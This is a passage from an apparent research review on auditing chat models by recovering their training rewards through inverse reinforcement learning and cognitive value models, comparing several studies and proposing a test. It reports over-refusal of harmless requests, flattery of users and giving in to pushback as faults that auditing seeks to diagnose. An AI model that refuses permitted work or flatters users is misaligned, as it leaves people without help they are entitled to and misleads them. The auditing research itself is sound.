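AuditBench mainly tests whether an auditor can notice a behaviour. All 56 models first learned their behaviours from examples or documents, so an agent that noticed flattery and attributed it to a reward for user approval would have passed the test with the wrong explanation.

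### Inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which researchers have long used in robotics, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For a chat model, the steps are roughly these:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the starting model and the trained model.
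2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers, called features. They might count insults or words, or come from a language model's internal activations.
3. Choose a form for the reward, such as a weighted sum of the features.
4. Adjust the weights until the trained model's answers score higher than the starting model's.
5. Compare the result with the true reward, if it is known, or train a new copy of the starting model on the recovered reward and see whether it behaves like the original.

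Suppose the starting model's answer has 40 words and two insults, and the trained model's has 20 words and none. A reward that subtracts a point for each insult puts the trained model's answer 2 points ahead, and so does a reward that subtracts a point for every ten words. To tell the two rewards apart, the researcher needs prompts where the trained model's answer has fewer insults but is no shorter.

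The weights in step 4 apply to the features the researcher chose, but an auditor wants to know the weights on the developer's reward terms. A single term, such as a reward for user approval, might depend on hundreds of those features.

### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models with PPO to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward as a weighted sum of the starting model's internal activations. The recovered rewards correctly separated toxic from non-toxic sentences 84 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one.

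These figures are less impressive because the researchers already knew that the reward concerned toxicity. They gave the method toxic sentences to represent the starting model and non-toxic ones to represent the trained model. A method that learns to separate the two groups will appear to have recovered a toxicity reward, whatever else the training changed.

Training new models on the recovered rewards gave a more demanding test:

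| Probability of toxic text | Starting model | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. The larger model's result is weak evidence because even the true reward had hardly changed its behaviour.

For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data. They compared eight versions that were about equally good at identifying toxic text. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave non-toxic sentences large rewards. They regard this variety as a strength, because each version could reflect a different human preference and a developer could choose among them.

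Some of those differences may not matter, because adding the same number of points to every answer to a prompt does not change the trained model.

### Putting a range on the answer

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) later tried to measure how much the answers leave undecided. In *The Alignment Auditor*, they calculate a probability for every possible set of weights instead of picking one. They start with a bell curve around zero for each weight, then use the standard preference formula to update the curves with each pair of answers. If the curves are still wide at the end, many different rewards fit the evidence.

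They tested this separately on a toxicity reward and a helpfulness reward, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. The helpfulness reward was harder to recover. The recovered version ranked the trained model's answer above the starting model's in only about 73 per cent of pairs, and using a larger model barely raised that share.

The researchers fed in the data in five rounds and report that the range of plausible rewards shrank dramatically compared with a single round. Their measure, the logarithm of the range's volume, fell from −196 to −897. But this drop is spread over all the weights. If there were 2,048 weights, one for each dimension of Llama-3.2-1B's internal representation, the typical uncertainty in a single weight fell by only about 16 per cent.

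The recovered reward can also be wrong even when the range is narrow. Suppose a developer rewarded accuracy, but the researcher's features describe only length and politeness. If accurate answers tend to be longer, the method will infer a reward for length, and more data will narrow the range around that wrong result. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the choice of features.

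Training a model on a recovered reward is a good way to expose a poor reconstruction. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, changing the subject or breaking off. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward and left the text fluent. An auditor who only checked how a recovered reward ranks existing answers could miss this kind of failure, but the test requires a copy of the starting model to train.

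### Recovering the total, but not its parts

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, came closest to testing a reward with several terms. Their method doesn't need the internal activations of either model, only answers. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network gives every answer a score $r$, and the probability that it picks answer $i$ is

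$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the others score 0, the network has a 65 per cent chance of picking it, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. The constant $Z$ from the formula for the optimum cancels here too, so nobody has to calculate it.

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models, then recovered each reward from up to 50,000 pairs of answers. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which contradicts its own results. The recovered and true rewards ranked a pair of answers in the same order 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

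They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no preference. The match was much looser when measured by KL divergence. The starting model's divergence from the original trained model was 0.046, and the new model's was still 0.024, so training on the recovered reward closed only about half the gap.

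ArmoRM, one of the five reward models, combines scores for several qualities. It was the hardest to recover, with the lowest correlation and the lowest share of comparisons won. Beigi and colleagues compared only the total rewards, so they didn't test whether their method could recover the separate scores or their weights.

They did split the recovered rewards in another way, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. In a case of excessive length, they found 22 suspicious features, with GPT-4o labels that fell under verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In a case of over-refusal, they found 19, covering stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Penalising those 19 features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones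 rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

That is useful for repairing a model, but it does little to help an auditor find the cause. The researchers needed about 100 to 500 examples already labelled as showing the fault to identify the suspicious features. The features therefore describe what over-refusal looks like inside the recovered reward. An auditor can't tell from them whether the true reward put too much weight on safety, put too little on helpfulness, or came from unbalanced comparisons.

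All these methods also attribute every difference between the two models to a reward. In OLMo 3, for example, IRL would have inferred a reward for giving in to pushback, although Blank and colleagues traced that behavior to the choice of models that wrote the training answers.

### Weights for honesty and kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, took a different approach. They borrowed a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues (2020) had developed to explain how people talk about a friend's bad cake. It assumes that a speaker wants to inform the listener, to be kind, and to appear to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The value of saying $u$ about something that deserves $s$ stars is

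$$U(u, s) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u, s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

and the speaker chooses remarks with higher values more often. $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true number of stars. $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the number of stars the listener will expect on average. $U_{\text{pre}}$ is higher when the listener is more likely to infer the balance that the speaker wants to project. Each ω is the weight on one of these goals.

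Take a cake that deserves one star, and leave appearances out for simplicity. With invented figures for how a listener understands each remark, the values are:

| Remark | Chance that the listener infers one star | Stars expected | Weights 0.7 inform, 0.3 kind | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.3 inform, 0.7 kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.20** | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| "Not amazing" | 25% | 2.5 | −0.22 | **0.56** | 1.33 |
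| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −1.78 | 0.10 | **1.98** |

Asked about a bad cake, an honest speaker says it was terrible, a kind one says it was amazing, and one who cares equally about honesty and kindness says it was not amazing. Researchers can therefore estimate how much weight a speaker gives to each by finding the weights that make many such choices most probable. Murthy and colleagues gave chat models eight possible remarks about cakes, poems and presentations that deserved between one and five stars. They also asked the models whether each remark was literally true of each rating, because the calculation depends on what the words mean.

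Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, tested with different amounts of reasoning, projected more concern for informing the listener when reasoning was turned on. On a scale from 0 (wholly kind) to 1 (wholly informative), the projected balance rose by about 0.2. On new data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random, so they explained the choices better than chance, but not dramatically better.

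The researchers then told the models to make the listener feel good rather than give informative feedback. The models put less weight on being informative and more on how they came across, and the balance they projected moved sharply towards kindness, but the weight on actual kindness stayed low. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for flattery, in which a speaker cares more about seeming kind than about the listener. They haven't yet tested this prediction on models trained to flatter.

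They also tracked how these weights changed while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on each of two comparison datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO, which gave eight versions. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher weight on informing, and Anthropic's hh-rlhf led to a higher weight on kindness. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm, and the weight on informing was higher for Qwen than for Llama throughout.

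### Why a fitted weight isn't a reward weight

The ω in the polite-speech model is different from the $w$ in a developer's reward, though the two look alike. Murthy and colleagues changed the fitted weights without any training, by instructing the model to make the listener feel good. An auditor who read a high weight on appearances as a sign of a reward for user approval could therefore be measuring the effect of a system prompt.

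All the PPO experiments used ArmoRM as the reward model, yet Qwen and Llama finished with different weights on informing, as the theory predicts for different starting models.

The fitted weights also depend on which goals the researchers include. If a developer had rewarded short answers and the model therefore preferred "terrible" to "not amazing", the method would attribute the choice to the goal of being informative, because brevity isn't one of the three goals. The model might also behave differently when it writes a page of feedback on a business plan than when it picks from eight remarks about a cake.

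### What an outside auditor could use

The methods differ mainly in how much access they need and in what they recover:

| Source | Needs, besides the trained model's answers | Recovers | Known rewards used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Control over the text format, for two of the three best tools | A named behaviour | None |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | The starting model's answers and internal activations | A total reward | Toxicity only |
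| Bou and colleagues | The starting model's answers and internal features | A range of total rewards | Toxicity and helpfulness, one at a time |
| Beigi and colleagues | The starting model's answers, and labelled faults for the diagnosis | A total reward and its features | Five, one of them with several terms |
| Murthy and colleagues | Nothing | Three weights that describe behaviour | ArmoRM, but without comparing its terms with the fitted weights |

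The three IRL methods need the starting model, which an outside auditor of a commercial product doesn't have. An auditor could use an older release instead, but the recovered reward would then reflect every change between the two releases, including changes to the example answers and the pretraining.

None of these studies tested whether an auditor can recover the weights of a reward with several known terms. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) derives mathematical conditions under which the separate terms of a reward can be identified. But it assumes access to people's comparisons between options, which are available to a developer but not to an outsider.

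Researchers could run the missing test on small open models. They would train 20 copies of one starting model on a sum of approval, correctness and safety rewards, making one of four changes to each copy: a heavier approval weight, a lighter correctness weight, a smaller β, or a few hundred flattering examples before the reward training. An auditor would try to name each copy's change after seeing only its answers and those of one unaltered model. An auditor guessing at random would get 10 or more of the 20 right only about once in 70 attempts.
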